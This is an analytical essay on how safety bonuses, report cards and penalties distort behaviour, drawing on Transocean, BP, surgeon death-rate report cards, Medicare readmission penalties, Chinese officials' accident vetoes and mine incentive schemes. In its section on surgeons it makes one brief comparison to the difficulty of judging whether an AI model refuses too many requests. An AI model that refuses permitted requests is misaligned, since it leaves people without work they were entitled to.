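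The two investigations differed on the role of cost-cutting. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reports that the panel found no evidence that BP had intentionally scrimped on safety to cut costs, while the U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed "drastic cost-cutting". Both could be right, because an executive can cut a maintenance budget without intending to make a refinery more dangerous, particularly if the safety number he watches keeps improving.

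Half of the bonus depended on cutting costs, which would have discouraged upkeep whatever the safety measure was. The safety part did nothing to counter this because it rewarded something other than upkeep. This evidence therefore doesn't go far enough to support commentators who blame the safety bonus for the explosion.

### Transocean's "best year"

The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees. In April 2011, the company told shareholders that, by its own statistical measures, 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, called this claim the corporate public relations blunder of the year.

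The US Securities and Exchange Commission pressed the company to explain its figures. The reply, Transocean (2011), sets out how safety determined a quarter of each executive's target bonus, with two measures counting equally:

| Measure | Target | Result in 2010 | Payout under the formula | Actual payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | 0.73 | 0.74 | 95.2% | 0% |
| Potential severity rate | 38.0 | 35.4 | 134.8% | 134.8% |
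| Safety part overall | | | 115% | 67.4% |

Transocean's injury rate included deaths, although Barr wrote that the statistics ignored the 11 people killed. Each death added no more to the rate than an injury that needed slightly more than first aid.

The potential severity rate was meant to correct that fault. Managers scored each incident by how badly it could have hurt someone, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death, and the company divided the total by hours worked. But each incident received a single score of at most 30, regardless of the number of victims. As described, the measure would have scored the explosion no higher than a falling tool that could have killed one person.

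Under the formula, the executives would have received more than their full target for safety in the year of the explosion. The chief executive, Steven Newman, recommended paying nothing for the injury rate, and the board's pay committee agreed because of the deaths. The committee had been stricter before, paying nothing for safety in 2008, largely because of deaths that year, and cancelling the executives' entire bonus in 2009 after deaths in four regions. Transocean did not explain why it reduced their bonuses less in 2010, after a worse disaster.

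Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011) puts Newman's total bonus at $374,062 and reports that safety accounted for a quarter of the executives' bonuses. That was safety's weight in the target bonus, but the largest financial part paid nothing, so safety made up about 38 percent of what they received, or roughly $140,000 for Newman. After the press coverage, the executives said they would give their safety bonuses to the victims' families. Dittrick's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* reports that they described the decision as voluntary. SkyTruth's *Transocean Donates Bonuses to Victim’s Families* (2011) puts the total of these bonuses at $250,000.

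The records show that the company's measures could rate a year as its best for safety despite the worst accident in its history. This supports a narrower criticism than the one made by critics who saw the payments as a reward for a disaster. The records don't show that anyone on the rig took a risk because of the safety bonus.

### What managers say moves them

Financial results usually count for more than safety in managers' bonuses, and often for far more in those of the most senior leaders. At Transocean, for example, one measure of cash flow had twice the weight of safety.

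In *Do incentives work?*, Maslen and Hopkins (2014) asked whether such bonuses affect what senior managers do day to day. They used interviews, observation and company documents to study 11 companies in oil and gas, petrochemicals, pipelines and mining. Managers were uncomfortable with the idea that money might influence their decisions about safety. Maslen and Hopkins nevertheless concluded that incentives do affect managers' priorities and behaviour, partly because people want approval and want others to recognize their contribution. *Paying Bonuses for Safety* (Maslen and Hopkins, 2014), a conference paper on the same research, adds the need to belong as another reason.

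If they are right, the amount of money matters less than the calculation about the refinery manager implies. A manager can learn what his boss cares about from a small item in a bonus plan, and he may respond to that more than to the cash. This helps process safety if the plan includes it. But he can also learn from a 50 percent weight for costs, like the one at Texas City, that his boss cares about costs. She can praise him for a low budget every year, but she has nothing to praise when an explosion doesn't happen.

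The study is good evidence of how managers explain their choices but weaker evidence of what caused them, since people don't always know why they acted. It does not test whether companies that pay for process safety have fewer major accidents. Maslen and Hopkins conclude that companies that use incentives for financial results must also use them for safety, especially for preventing major accidents.

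### Holding bonuses back

One remedy is deferred pay, an idea borrowed from finance. The company holds back part of a bonus for several years and cancels it if serious harm emerges. A related rule, clawback, requires a manager to return money already paid.

Deferring bonuses works better against delayed damage than against a small, constant risk. Suppose the refinery manager's company holds each $100,000 bonus for ten years, and his neglect doubles the yearly risk of disaster throughout. His chance of keeping the bonus falls from about 99 to 98 percent, so he loses about $1,000 on average. That is ten times the $100 he would lose under a one-year rule, but only a fifth of the $5,000 he gains by skipping repairs.

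Deferring bonuses works better in the case of the corroding pipe. Suppose that three years of neglect give it a 1-in-10 chance of causing a disaster between the fourth year and the tenth. With ordinary annual bonuses, a manager who leaves after three years gains $15,000 for saving money on repairs and risks nothing. If the company is still holding his three bonuses during the later years, his expected loss from neglect is $30,000, so he is better off doing the repairs.

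The departed manager may object that his successor had years to inspect the pipe, and that he shouldn't lose his bonus because of her negligence. A careful manager can also lose a bonus through bad luck. People will want higher pay to accept these risks, or will value a distant bonus so little that it barely affects how they work. Somebody also has to be willing to cancel the bonus, and Transocean's pay committee treated deaths differently in each of three years.

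Executives often already receive deferred pay in company shares. In early 2010, Transocean gave Newman long-term awards with a target value of $5.4 million, far more than his safety bonus. Half were options and half were units whose value depended on three years of shareholder returns. The company's average share price fell from about $87 before February 2010 to about $64 before the end of October, and similar units granted to executives in 2008 paid nothing. Executives therefore had much more to lose from a disaster through their share awards than through the safety bonus. The awards did not prevent this disaster, but a single company's experience cannot show how many accidents such awards prevent.

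### Paying for process safety

The other remedy is to reward managers for controlling signs of danger that appear often enough to measure. At Texas City, one such sign was losses of containment, or leaks. These rose from 399 to 607, an increase that chance alone would produce far less than once in a million times if leaks occur independently. BP thus had a strong warning within two years, while its injury rate gave the opposite impression. The company tracked the leaks but did not manage them, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. The Baker Panel later recommended that BP develop better process safety indicators, covering both preventive work and incidents.

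But managers can game process measures too. BP's environmental reports counted an oil spill only if it was larger than one barrel, so a manager paid on that count would have a reason to underestimate the size of spills. Staff at Texas City also habitually ticked off safety requirements they had not met. The 95 percent completion rate in 2002 may therefore have included some work that was never done, and the later fall to 79 percent may overstate the drop in work actually completed.

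An overall completion rate can also hide which jobs are left undone. At the end of 2004, Texas City had completed only 33 percent of the actions from its process safety incident investigations, well below its overall rate for process safety actions. A manager paid on the overall rate could raise it by finishing the easy jobs first. *Rewarding safety performance* (Chadwick-Jones, 2022) lists managers' fixation on short-term measures among the side effects of safety bonuses. Basing bonuses on overdue inspections instead of injuries wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

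These weaknesses are a reason to have outsiders check the figures. The Baker Panel recommended an independent monitor who would report to BP's directors for five years on safety improvements. Such a monitor could inspect a valve that the records list as repaired, and would have no bonus that depended on the result.

A company can also stop paying managers to postpone repairs. If it sets the refinery's repair budget separately and excludes any underspending from the cost bonus, the manager no longer earns $5,000 by skipping repairs. A modest reward for process safety then doesn't have to outweigh that $5,000.

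## Avoiding risky cases and giving up after a failure

A surgeon can avoid risk by turning away a patient, just as the roofers can turn down the steep church roof, but a refinery manager has to run whatever units the refinery has. The surgeon doesn't need to falsify any records to avoid risk this way, and he may perform every operation he accepts superbly. His figures don't include the harm, because it falls on the patients he turns away.

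Refusing a risky case can also be good judgement. Suppose a man of 70 has blocked heart arteries and failing kidneys. He has a 60 percent chance of surviving the next year with drugs alone, and an 80 percent chance with bypass surgery, which routes blood around the blockages. His death would go on a surgeon's record only if he had the operation. A surgeon who declines to operate to protect that record lowers the man's chance of survival. If the two chances were reversed, declining would be justified caution.

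Colleagues would see the same refusal in both cases. To tell them apart, they would need to know the man's real chances, which even the surgeon can only estimate. The surgeon may also have persuaded himself that the patient was too frail. The same difficulty arises in judging whether an AI model refuses too many requests. A surgeon's refusal can even help the patient if it sends him to a better surgeon.

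### How a death rate can fall while more patients die

Suppose a surgeon sees 1,000 patients over five years. Of the 900 healthier ones, 2 percent die after surgery. The other 100 are like the man of 70, so 20 percent would die with surgery and 40 percent without it.

| | Operates on everyone | Declines the 100 sickest |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1,000 | 900 |
| Deaths after surgery | 38 | 18 |
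| Measured death rate | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Deaths among patients declined | 0 | 40 |
| All deaths | 38 | 58 |

By declining the sickest patients, the surgeon nearly halves his measured death rate, and 20 more people die.

The standard remedy is risk adjustment, which compares the deaths among a surgeon's patients with the number expected for patients as ill as his. If the adjustment is accurate, he gains nothing by refusing anyone. He has 38 deaths against 38 expected if he operates on everyone, and 18 against 18 if he declines the sickest. But if the records miss half of the extra danger, the formula predicts 11 percent deaths among the sickest patients instead of 20. He then has 38 deaths against 29 expected and appears 31 percent worse than average, unless he turns those 100 patients away, in which case he appears average again.

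Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give several reasons why surgeons may avoid sick patients despite risk adjustment. One is that doctors know things about a patient that the database doesn't include. For example, a record may correctly list diabetes without showing how severe it is. Another is that avoiding sick patients can hide a surgeon's weakness. If skill matters most with very sick patients, a poor surgeon who treats only healthy ones will get results almost as good as an excellent surgeon's, and his lack of skill won't show in the published figures.

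The third reason is that sicker patients make a surgeon's results depend more on luck, even if the risk adjustment is right on average. Among ten patients who each have a 20 percent risk of dying, the chance of at least two more deaths than expected is about one in eight. Among ten with a 2 percent risk, it is less than one in a thousand. A surgeon who fears landing at the bottom of a published list therefore has a reason to prefer low-risk patients, especially if he operates on few patients a year.

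### Published death rates in New York and Pennsylvania

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after bypass surgery, both raw and adjusted for risk. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both hospital and surgeon rates in November of that year. Insurers and large employers used such information to choose hospitals and doctors, so a surgeon with a bad rating could lose business, even though no bonus depended on the report cards.

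A study limited to patients who had the operation would miss the 40 deaths in the example. Dranove and colleagues instead followed Medicare patients who had suffered a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. Nearly everyone who survives the first hours of a heart attack goes to hospital, so surgeons can't choose who belongs to this group. The researchers compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere from 1987 to 1994.

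After publication began, patients who had bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier than before. The amount of hospital care they had needed in the previous year, used as a measure of illness, fell by about 4 to 5 percent relative to other states. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such fall. They became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a bypass within a year, from a base of 13.1 percent, but the increase was entirely among healthier patients. Sicker patients had less angioplasty, an alternative procedure that opens arteries with a balloon. Treatment also became slower, with fewer patients having either procedure on the first day.

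For the healthier patients, the extra surgery did little good. Among patients who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, readmissions for heart failure rose by more than 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent, and second heart attacks also became more common. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in another. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

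The evidence that surgeons operated on healthier patients is stronger than the evidence that this harmed sicker ones. Bypasses and angioplasties for sicker patients fell by less than 2 points combined, so the missing operations alone could hardly have caused more than 2 points of extra heart failure. Delays and greater caution in other treatment would have to explain much of the rest. Dranove and colleagues think this is plausible because hospitals changed many other practices in response to the report cards, but they did not observe those changes directly. When they compared the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, bypasses for sicker patients did fall significantly, by almost 1 point, and the results still showed harm to those patients.

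### Studies that found better care

Earlier studies of New York had reached the opposite conclusion. Dranove and colleagues cite two, from 1994 and 1998, which looked at patients who had undergone surgery and found that care had improved greatly. When Dranove and colleagues looked at surgery patients in their own data, they too found an apparent success, with deaths within a year falling by about 1 percentage point and no consistent sign that sicker patients did worse.

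They attribute this fall to the healthier mix of patients, but better surgery may have contributed. The fall was still about 1 point after they adjusted for whether a patient had been in hospital the year before. Surgeons must therefore have selected patients using details missing from the insurance claims, operated more successfully, or both. Other research found that poorly rated hospitals had changed how they cared for patients.

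Surveys of doctors conflict as well. In one, 63 percent of heart surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59 percent of cardiologists said it was harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients. In others, doctors said the report cards made little difference to their decisions. Surgeons may not want to admit turning patients away to protect their ratings, so the 63 percent is striking, though some of those refusals may have been sensible.

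Report cards also helped some sick patients find better hospitals. Sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, and Dranove and colleagues use teaching status as a rough sign of quality. For those patients, being refused by one surgeon may have led to better treatment.

California and Wisconsin published hospital deaths grouped by illness instead of by operation, so a hospital couldn't remove a heart attack patient from its figures by refusing him surgery. Dranove and colleagues found no robust change in who received bypasses in those states, and heart failure became slightly less common among heart attack patients. Counting everyone with the illness may therefore discourage hospitals from avoiding risky patients. But doctors may have ignored these report cards because they relied on cruder hospital records.

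Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a blog post on this research, concludes that report cards affect quality and patient selection only when they are public. If so, keeping them private would stop surgeons from avoiding risky patients because of the scores, but would also lose the improvement in quality. The conclusion rests on a few studies, but it fits the economic argument, since surgeons have little reason to protect a score that affects neither their pay nor their reputation.

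### Penalties for readmissions

Medicare's readmission penalty puts money behind a risk-adjusted measure. For each condition it covers, Medicare compares a hospital's readmissions with those it would expect at an average hospital treating similar patients. A ratio of 1.10 means 10 percent more than expected. Gupta (2020), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, sets out the formula in an appendix:

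penalty rate = sum over conditions of [(ratio − 1, or 0 if that is negative) × payments for the condition] ÷ total payments

A hospital might receive $100 million a year from Medicare, including $5 million for heart failure and $4 million for pneumonia. If its readmission ratios are 1.10 for heart failure and 0.90 for pneumonia, its penalty rate is 0.10 × 5 ÷ 100, or 0.5 percent, which costs it $500,000 a year. Its good record on pneumonia earns nothing and doesn't offset the bad one on heart failure. While a condition's ratio is above 1, each readmission the hospital avoids for that condition lowers the penalty, unless the penalty is still capped at 3 percent.

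Each penalty depends on three years of results and takes effect two years after that period ends, so results from 2026 would affect the penalties for 2028, 2029 and 2030. Pooling three years reduces the effect of luck, but a hospital that improves today waits years for most of its reward.

A hospital can lower its readmission ratio by caring for patients better before they go home or by checking on them afterwards. It can also become more reluctant to admit those who come back. When a heart failure patient arrives breathless 28 days after discharge, doctors can admit him, or they can treat him in the emergency department and send him home, which doesn't count as a readmission. Sending him home is the right decision for some patients, but the penalty gives the hospital a reason to do it for all of them.

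Gupta (2021) isolated the penalty's effect by comparing hospitals that faced stronger and weaker incentives under the rules. He attributes two-thirds of the fall in readmissions over the period to hospitals' responses to the penalty, and about half of that effect to better care. He also found that the penalty reduced deaths from heart attacks. An earlier version of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* put the fall in readmissions at 5 percent and the fall in deaths within thirty days at 3 percent. It examined both better treatment and changes in admitting behaviour as explanations. On this account, the scheme saved lives even though part of the measured improvement came from hospitals admitting fewer returning patients.

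Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, reassessed the earlier evidence, produced new estimates and concluded that the penalty programme had little effect on readmissions. Published estimates of the fall in the readmission rate range from almost nothing to about 1 percentage point.

Gupta, David and Kim, in *The Effect of Performance Pay Incentives on Market Frictions*, studied records from a large home nursing company. The company gave more care to heart patients from hospitals at greater risk of a penalty, particularly hospitals that sent it more patients. The penalties therefore also affected a company that Medicare wasn't penalizing. The extra care does not appear to have reduced readmissions, so it isn't clear how much it helped.

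The dispute about deaths is more serious. Some medical researchers have reported that deaths among heart failure and pneumonia patients rose after the programme began, which could mean that hospitals turned away people who needed to be admitted. Gupta's favourable result concerns heart attacks, so both findings could be right. The rise in deaths may also have begun before the penalty or had other causes, whereas Gupta compares hospitals under different amounts of pressure at the same time.

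A changing mix of patients can also make hospital care look more dangerous. Suppose a hospital admits 100 heart failure patients and 10 die. The next year it treats the 20 mildest cases at home, where all of them survive, and 10 of the other 80 die. Its death rate has risen from 10 to 12.5 percent, but the number of deaths hasn't changed. This is the reverse of the surgeon's case. Researchers can avoid both errors by following everyone with the disease, including people the hospital doesn't admit.

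### Where a threshold puts the pressure

Medicare has a separate penalty for harm that patients suffer in hospital, such as infections and certain complications of surgery. It combines several risk-adjusted measures into a score, ranks the hospitals, and takes 1 percent of Medicare payments from the worst-scoring quarter. A hospital with $100 million in payments loses $1 million if it falls just inside that quarter and nothing if it falls just outside. A much worse hospital of the same size could prevent dozens of infections and still lose the full $1 million, so it has little financial reason to make modest improvements. Because the penalty depends on rank, a quarter of hospitals will incur it even if all of them become safer.

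The same problem affects simpler threshold targets. Suppose a factory manager earns $10,000 if the factory records no more than four injuries in a year. It normally has one injury in the last three months, and he could halve that risk by taking more care. The value of that care to him depends on how many injuries the factory has had by the end of September:

| Injuries so far | Chance of bonus with usual care | Chance with half the risk | Average gain from extra care |
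|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 100% | $170 |
| 2 | 92% | 99% | $660 |
| 3 | 74% | 91% | $1,740 |
| 4 | 37% | 61% | $2,390 |
| 5 or more | 0% | 0% | $0 |

Extra care prevents the same amount of harm in every row of the table, but the manager gains most when he is right at the limit and nothing once he has passed it. A bonus that fell by $2,000 for every injury would make the extra care worth $1,000 to him in every row, as long as the bonus had not run out. Likewise, officials near China's death ceilings had the strongest reason to manage the last few deaths of the year, and a surgeon close to a cut-off for deaths would be most tempted to refuse the next very sick patient.

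### Chinese cities after a major accident

In *Remedy or Retreat?*, Chen, He, Liu and Zhou (2025) studied what Chinese officials did after a failure had damaged their prospects. SCCEI, a Stanford University centre on China's economy, describes the study in its brief *How Zero-Tolerance Accountability Rules Can Produce “Lying Flat” Officials*. The researchers collected daily records for 276 cities from 2015 to 2022 and identified every major workplace accident, meaning one that killed at least three people. They compared local government activity in the 28 days before and after each accident. Nobody can predict the exact day of an accident, so a sudden change on that day probably reflects a response to it.

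Before 2018, a major accident damaged officials' careers without ending them. In the weeks after such an accident, new firm registrations in the city rose by about 9.7 percent. Officials are judged partly on economic growth, and they can increase registrations by processing pending applications faster. The new firms had less capital on average, which suggests that officials were approving weaker applications to raise the count.

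Environmental penalties also rose by about 2.8 percent. Officials seem to have done some good here, because sulphur dioxide emissions from monitored businesses fell significantly. Younger mayors and others with better prospects of promotion responded most, as one would expect if they were trying to rescue their careers.

In 2018, China made major accidents a "one-vote veto" item, meaning that a single failure cancels an official's other achievements and blocks promotion. Most provinces issued their own rules that year. After the change, neither registrations nor environmental penalties rose significantly following an accident. The response shrank most among the younger officials who had previously done the most to compensate for accidents. According to SCCEI, the central government acknowledged in a 2019 document that overusing vetoes had led officials to "lie flat", or stop making an effort.

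The loss of the compensating response is not quite the same as giving up, because there is no sign that officials did less of this work after an accident than before it. Registrations and penalties showed no significant change. The lost response was a temporary burst of extra activity, part of which had consisted of approving weaker firms. Officials may have slackened in ways these measures miss. Tu and Gong, in *Bureaucratic Shirking in China*, distinguish evading responsibility, shifting it to someone else and reframing it, none of which would necessarily show up in a count of new firms.

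Accidents also became much rarer, which makes the later result less precise. With 39 major accidents in a year instead of 223, the margin of error on an annual estimate would be about 2.4 times as wide, other things equal. A smaller response could therefore have continued undetected.

### How final the promotion bar was

The national regulation, *地方党政领导干部安全生产责任制规定*, which took effect on 8 April 2018, is less severe than the brief suggests when it describes an accident permanently ruining an official's prospects. It bars leaders from promotion if investigators hold them responsible for an accident, but only "within prescribed time limits". Leaders who act to reduce the losses may receive a lighter penalty, and those who fully carried out their duties are not held responsible. The regulation also allows officials to be punished for serious neglect after they have moved, won promotion or retired,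 which would cover a case like that of the refinery manager who leaves before a pipe bursts.

Officials may not trust those exceptions. A bar of a few years may also be permanent in effect for a city leader in his fifties, who will soon be too old for promotion. Age is a weaker explanation for younger officials, who could wait out a temporary bar and had the most to gain from staying in favour. Yet their response fell the most, which suggests that they expected the damage to last.

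Some provinces already had vetoes for workplace safety before 2018, so that year was not a clean starting point either. In *不进则退*, 王 used the introduction of these vetoes to study provincial results from 2001 to 2014. The rules seem to have led provinces to compete on safety. A veto in one province was associated with better results in connected provinces that had the same rule and worse results in those without it. One possible explanation for the worse results is that dangerous businesses moved to places where accidents mattered less to officials, much as a high-risk patient turned away by one surgeon goes to another.

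### Whether the veto prevented accidents

Major accidents fell by more than 80 percent, from 223 in 2017 to 39 in 2022. We can't tell from these counts how much of the fall the veto caused, because workplace deaths had already been falling for years and the pandemic disrupted work in the later part of the period. A harsher penalty also gives officials more reason to conceal accidents or understate the number of dead. Caixin's *China Pushes Local Officials to Stop Hiding Accident Reports* (2026) says that in February 2026 the emergency management ministry promised tighter oversight of local governments that conceal or delay investigation reports. Officials who hide a report haven't necessarily hidden the accident, but the practice is a reason for caution about local figures.

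The veto may still have been worthwhile. If it caused only a tenth of the fall, it prevented about 18 major accidents and at least 54 deaths a year. It could deter neglect in every city, whereas later effort fell only in cities where an accident had happened. *Bureaucratic Incentives and Effectiveness of the One Child Policy in China* attributes 46 percent of the fall in China's fertility rate during the 1990s to a similar bar on promotion in family planning. But officials could control births far more directly than accidents, often by coercion, so such a bar may work less well for safety.

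The period before 2018 shows that people who can still recover from a failure may try to repair their record with the work their superiors will notice soonest. A mayor can register more firms within a month, but making his city's mines safer may take years. If his recovery depends on visible results, he has a reason to choose the quicker task even when the slower one would prevent the next accident.

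The response after 2018 fits the opposite problem, in which people who can't recover from a penalty have no reason to do better afterwards. The roofers face a mild version of this problem. After an injury on the 2nd of the month, they have no bonus to protect for four weeks, but they start again on the 1st of the next month. With a yearly bonus, an injury in January would leave them with no bonus to protect for eleven months.

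An employer can keep a heavy penalty for serious neglect and still give people something to gain after an accident. The exceptions in China's regulation could do this, but only if mayors believe investigators will recognize careful work even after people have died.

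## Evidence that safety pay can work, and designs that limit distortion

Supporters of safety pay point out that carelessness usually causes no injury. A roofer who doesn't wear a harness finishes sooner and nearly always comes down unhurt, so he learns that he can do without it. A regular reward gives him an immediate reason to take a precaution whose benefit he may never see.

*Safety Incentives* (Goodrum and Gangwar, 2004) describes the case for incentives as a claim that people repeat behaviour when something good follows it. Supporters think organizations of any size need incentives to keep workers interested in safety, according to IRMI's *Safety Incentive Programs*. Goodrum and Gangwar surveyed 252 construction workers at firms with incentive programmes, and 42 percent thought the programmes had extreme value, compared with 5 percent of safety managers. Only 4 percent of the workers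 named hidden accidents as a drawback, though their employers had handed out and collected the survey forms.

Supporters can also cite many favourable results. Houette and Mueller-Hirth (2022), in *Practices, preferences, and understandings of rewarding to improve safety in high-risk industries*, mention a 1989 review in which every study found that incentives improved safety or reduced accidents, at least for a while. They add that later programmes sometimes failed, particularly where managers lacked commitment or workers didn't value the reward. ENR's *The Prize Predicament* repeats a vendor's claim that its scratch cards cut accidents among its construction clients by an average of 57 percent. But the vendor had a commercial interest in the claim, and workers hiding injuries could produce the same figure.

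### Trading stamps at two mines

The best long-term evidence comes from two open-pit mines in the American West. *The Long-Term Effects of a Token Economy on Safety Performance* (Fox, Hopkins and Anger, 1987) describes a scheme that rewarded miners with trading stamps exchangeable for household goods. A uranium mine at Shirley Basin in Wyoming started the scheme in 1972 and kept it until mining stopped in 1983. The Navajo coal mine in Arizona adopted it in 1975 and was still using it eleven years later. Before the scheme, one mine lost about eight times the national average number of working days to injuries, and the other lost about three times the average.

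Each month, a miner received stamps if he had no injury that made him miss a day's work or required a doctor's care. He received more if nobody else under the same supervisor had such an injury. A truck driver at Shirley Basin could at first earn 1,000 stamps a month, enough for a spice rack after three months or a gas barbecue after 21. Committees of workers, supervisors and safety staff also awarded between 500 and 25,000 stamps for things like preventing an accident or making a suggestion that the mine adopted.

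An injured miner lost his stamps for one month if he missed a day or two of work, and for six months if he missed more than ten. Anyone who damaged equipment lost a month of stamps for every $2,000 of damage, up to six months, and his workmates lost their group stamps for the same period.

After the first year, the stamps cost Navajo roughly $25 per worker annually in 1970 dollars, but families cared about them. When the safety director at Shirley Basin left them out of eight pay envelopes as a test, one miner's spouse called to demand them and another drove more than 50 miles to collect them.

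| Measure | Shirley Basin | Navajo |
|---|---|---|
| Lost-time injuries after two years, as a share of the earlier average | 15% | 32% |
| Days lost at the end of the study, as a share of the earlier average | 11% | 2% |
| Average yearly cost of accidents before the scheme | $294,000 | $367,696 |
| Average yearly cost during the scheme | $29,000 | $38,972 |

The injury figures depend on reports, but Fox and colleagues had better checks on them than most researchers do. Miners at Shirley Basin filed their own claims with the state, and these matched the company's records perfectly. Government investigators also found no discrepancies. These checks would have revealed any reported injuries that the company left out of its log, but not injuries that miners kept to themselves.

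Fox and colleagues point out that the scheme penalized miners for hiding injuries. The penalty was weak, however. A miner caught hiding an injury lost a month's stamps, the same as if he had reported one that kept him home for a day. Even if the mine imposed both penalties, he lost less on average by hiding the injury if his chance of getting caught was below one half.

Basing the penalty on days missed also gave injured miners a reason to return early. At Navajo, lost-time injuries fell by about two-thirds and days lost by 98 percent, so the average injury kept a miner off work for perhaps a sixteenth as long. Fox and colleagues think the scheme quickly prevented the most serious accidents and only gradually reduced the others. Early returns could also explain some of why days lost fell more than injuries.

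Injured workers returning to work early can't explain the change in deaths and permanent disabilities. Navajo had two deaths and one permanent disability in the five years before the scheme, and none in the eleven years after it began. If the danger had stayed the same, there would have been about a 1 in 33 chance of all three falling in the first five years. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since the managers adopted the scheme partly because their recent record was so bad.

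The records of damaged equipment are more convincing than the injury reports, because a miner can hide a sore back more easily than a wrecked truck. The maintenance department recorded every repair, and outside auditors checked the costs. Less damage accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the money saved, so the miners were probably having fewer accidents, even if they left some injuries unreported.

Neither mine had a comparison group, and injuries at Shirley Basin were already falling before the stamp scheme began. But a general improvement in mining safety can't explain why both mines went from losing far more days than the national average to losing far fewer. Both mines already had frequent safety meetings, training and weekly inspections before the scheme, and Fox and colleagues warn that the stamps might not have worked without the training.

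### Contractors with and without incentives

Goodrum and Gangwar compared injury rates at 165 American construction firms, 59 percent of which had a safety incentive programme in 2001. Some firms did not supply all the figures.

| Cases per 100 full-time workers, 2001 | With a programme | Without one | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost-time cases | 1.45 | 4.99 | below 0.01 |
| Restricted-work cases | 1.26 | 2.53 | 0.06 |
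| All recordable cases | 4.20 | 5.46 | 0.20 |

The survey used the firms' own records, so it measured reported harm. But the figures do not fit the idea that workers were hiding minor injuries to win prizes. Subtracting lost-time cases from all recordable cases leaves about 2.75 milder injuries per 100 workers at firms with programmes and about 0.5 at the others. If a high ratio of minor to serious injuries is a sign of honest reporting, the firms without programmes appear to have reported less honestly. The figures could also mean that firms with programmes classified serious injuries as milder ones.

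Firms with programmes were also much bigger, averaging $101 million of work a year compared with $21 million, and bigger firms may have better training and record-keeping. Goodrum and Gangwar's figures on changes over time partly address this problem. Between 1999 and 2001, lost-time cases fell by 1.02 per 100 workers at firms with programmes and rose by 1.41 at the others, a statistically significant difference. But the improvement in insurance ratings since 1997 did not differ significantly between the two groups. These ratings reflect three years of compensation claims. Firms with programmes had better ratings throughout, perhaps because they were safer from the start.

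Firms that rewarded low injury counts did about as well as firms that rewarded safe behaviour. But there were only about 30 firms of each kind, so a moderate difference between the two designs could easily have gone undetected.

The benefits may also fade. *The effect of time on safety incentive programs* (Gangwar and Goodrum, 2005) found that the programmes became less effective over time, as many in the industry had suspected. The mines did not see this decline, possibly because they increased the number of stamps each year to keep up with prices in the redemption stores.

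### What employees say about safety bonuses

Sweden's nuclear regulator worried that bonuses at the country's three nuclear plants might weaken their safety culture. For *Bonussystem och dess inverkan på säkerheten*, Torbiörn and Mattson (2009) interviewed five people at each plant and found no sign that the bonuses harmed safe behaviour. Bonuses that depended partly on safety goals seemed to strengthen safe behaviour.

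The bonuses at all three plants had little effect on motivation or performance, so they were unlikely to do much damage. The result is therefore weak evidence about large bonuses. The study relied on what 15 people said and did not measure harm or reports. Torbiörn and Mattson describe it as a pilot that cannot establish cause and effect.

Employees at a multinational energy company were more critical. Part of their annual bonus depended on company-wide recordable injuries and releases of hazardous material. Chadwick-Jones reports that many of the 48 employees interviewed thought tying pay to these results could discourage people from reporting incidents or encourage them to reclassify incidents as less serious. Nearly all thought it had no tangible effect on safety. Some didn't understand how the company calculated the bonus, and others felt that nothing they did at one site could affect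 a company-wide result. Many said they already wanted to keep people safe and didn't need to be paid for it.

Chadwick-Jones concludes that companies should eventually stop basing annual bonuses on safety results, because the bonuses have little effect on safe behaviour and may hide risks and divert effort into reclassifying incidents. The energy company removed the injury measure from its bonus but kept the hazardous-release measure while it phased out the policy.

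A bonus could affect reporting without affecting safety, because an employee who can't tell whether his precautions will change a company-wide figure can still see that an unreported incident won't count against it. Like the Swedish study, this one relied on people's impressions, and nobody checked how many incidents had gone unreported. The interviewees also saw some value in the bonus, because including safety in it showed that the company cared about safety as well as profit and production.

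### Weak bonuses and fixed pay

The simplest way to reduce the temptation to hide injuries is to make the bonus smaller. If each roofer stood to lose $10 instead of $200, hiding a broken finger would save the crew $80 instead of $1,600. A smaller bonus also draws less effort away from work that nobody measures.

But a weak bonus does little to offset strong pay for output. The roofers lose $400 in output pay when they fit guardrails, and they won't give that up for a chance to keep $80. Their employer could instead pay the crew $400 for the half day it takes to fit the rails. The roofers would then lose nothing by fitting them, and nobody would lose money by reporting an injury. The crew might stretch the job to a whole day, but the employer could limit that by paying a set price for each length of rail.

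A fixed wage also removes the reward for rushing, at some cost in output, as with Santiago's bus drivers.

### Rewards for precautions and hazard reports

Paying workers for completing safety tasks, rather than for low injury counts, removes the financial incentive to hide injuries. For example, a roofer who earns a bonus for checking anchor points still gets it after reporting a broken finger.

A rewarded activity can become a formality. Winn, Seaman and Baldwin tested non-material rewards over six months in *Fall Protection Incentives in the Construction Industry* and found that workers completed more of a special inspection form and turned in more of the forms on time. This shows that rewards can change what people do for longer than a few days, but it doesn't show that fewer people fell.

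An employer can make activity pay harder to game by rewarding the condition of the site instead of the paperwork. The roofers' bonus might depend on how many of the open roof edges have a rail when an inspector arrives unannounced, so they would have to fit some rails to earn it.

Rewards for reporting hazards do more to limit distortion, because they give people a reason to reveal bad news. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) quotes OSHA as preferring incentives that encourage workers to identify hazards or help investigate injuries and near misses. OSHA's examples are modest, such as T-shirts for safety committee members and a party when everyone has finished safety training.

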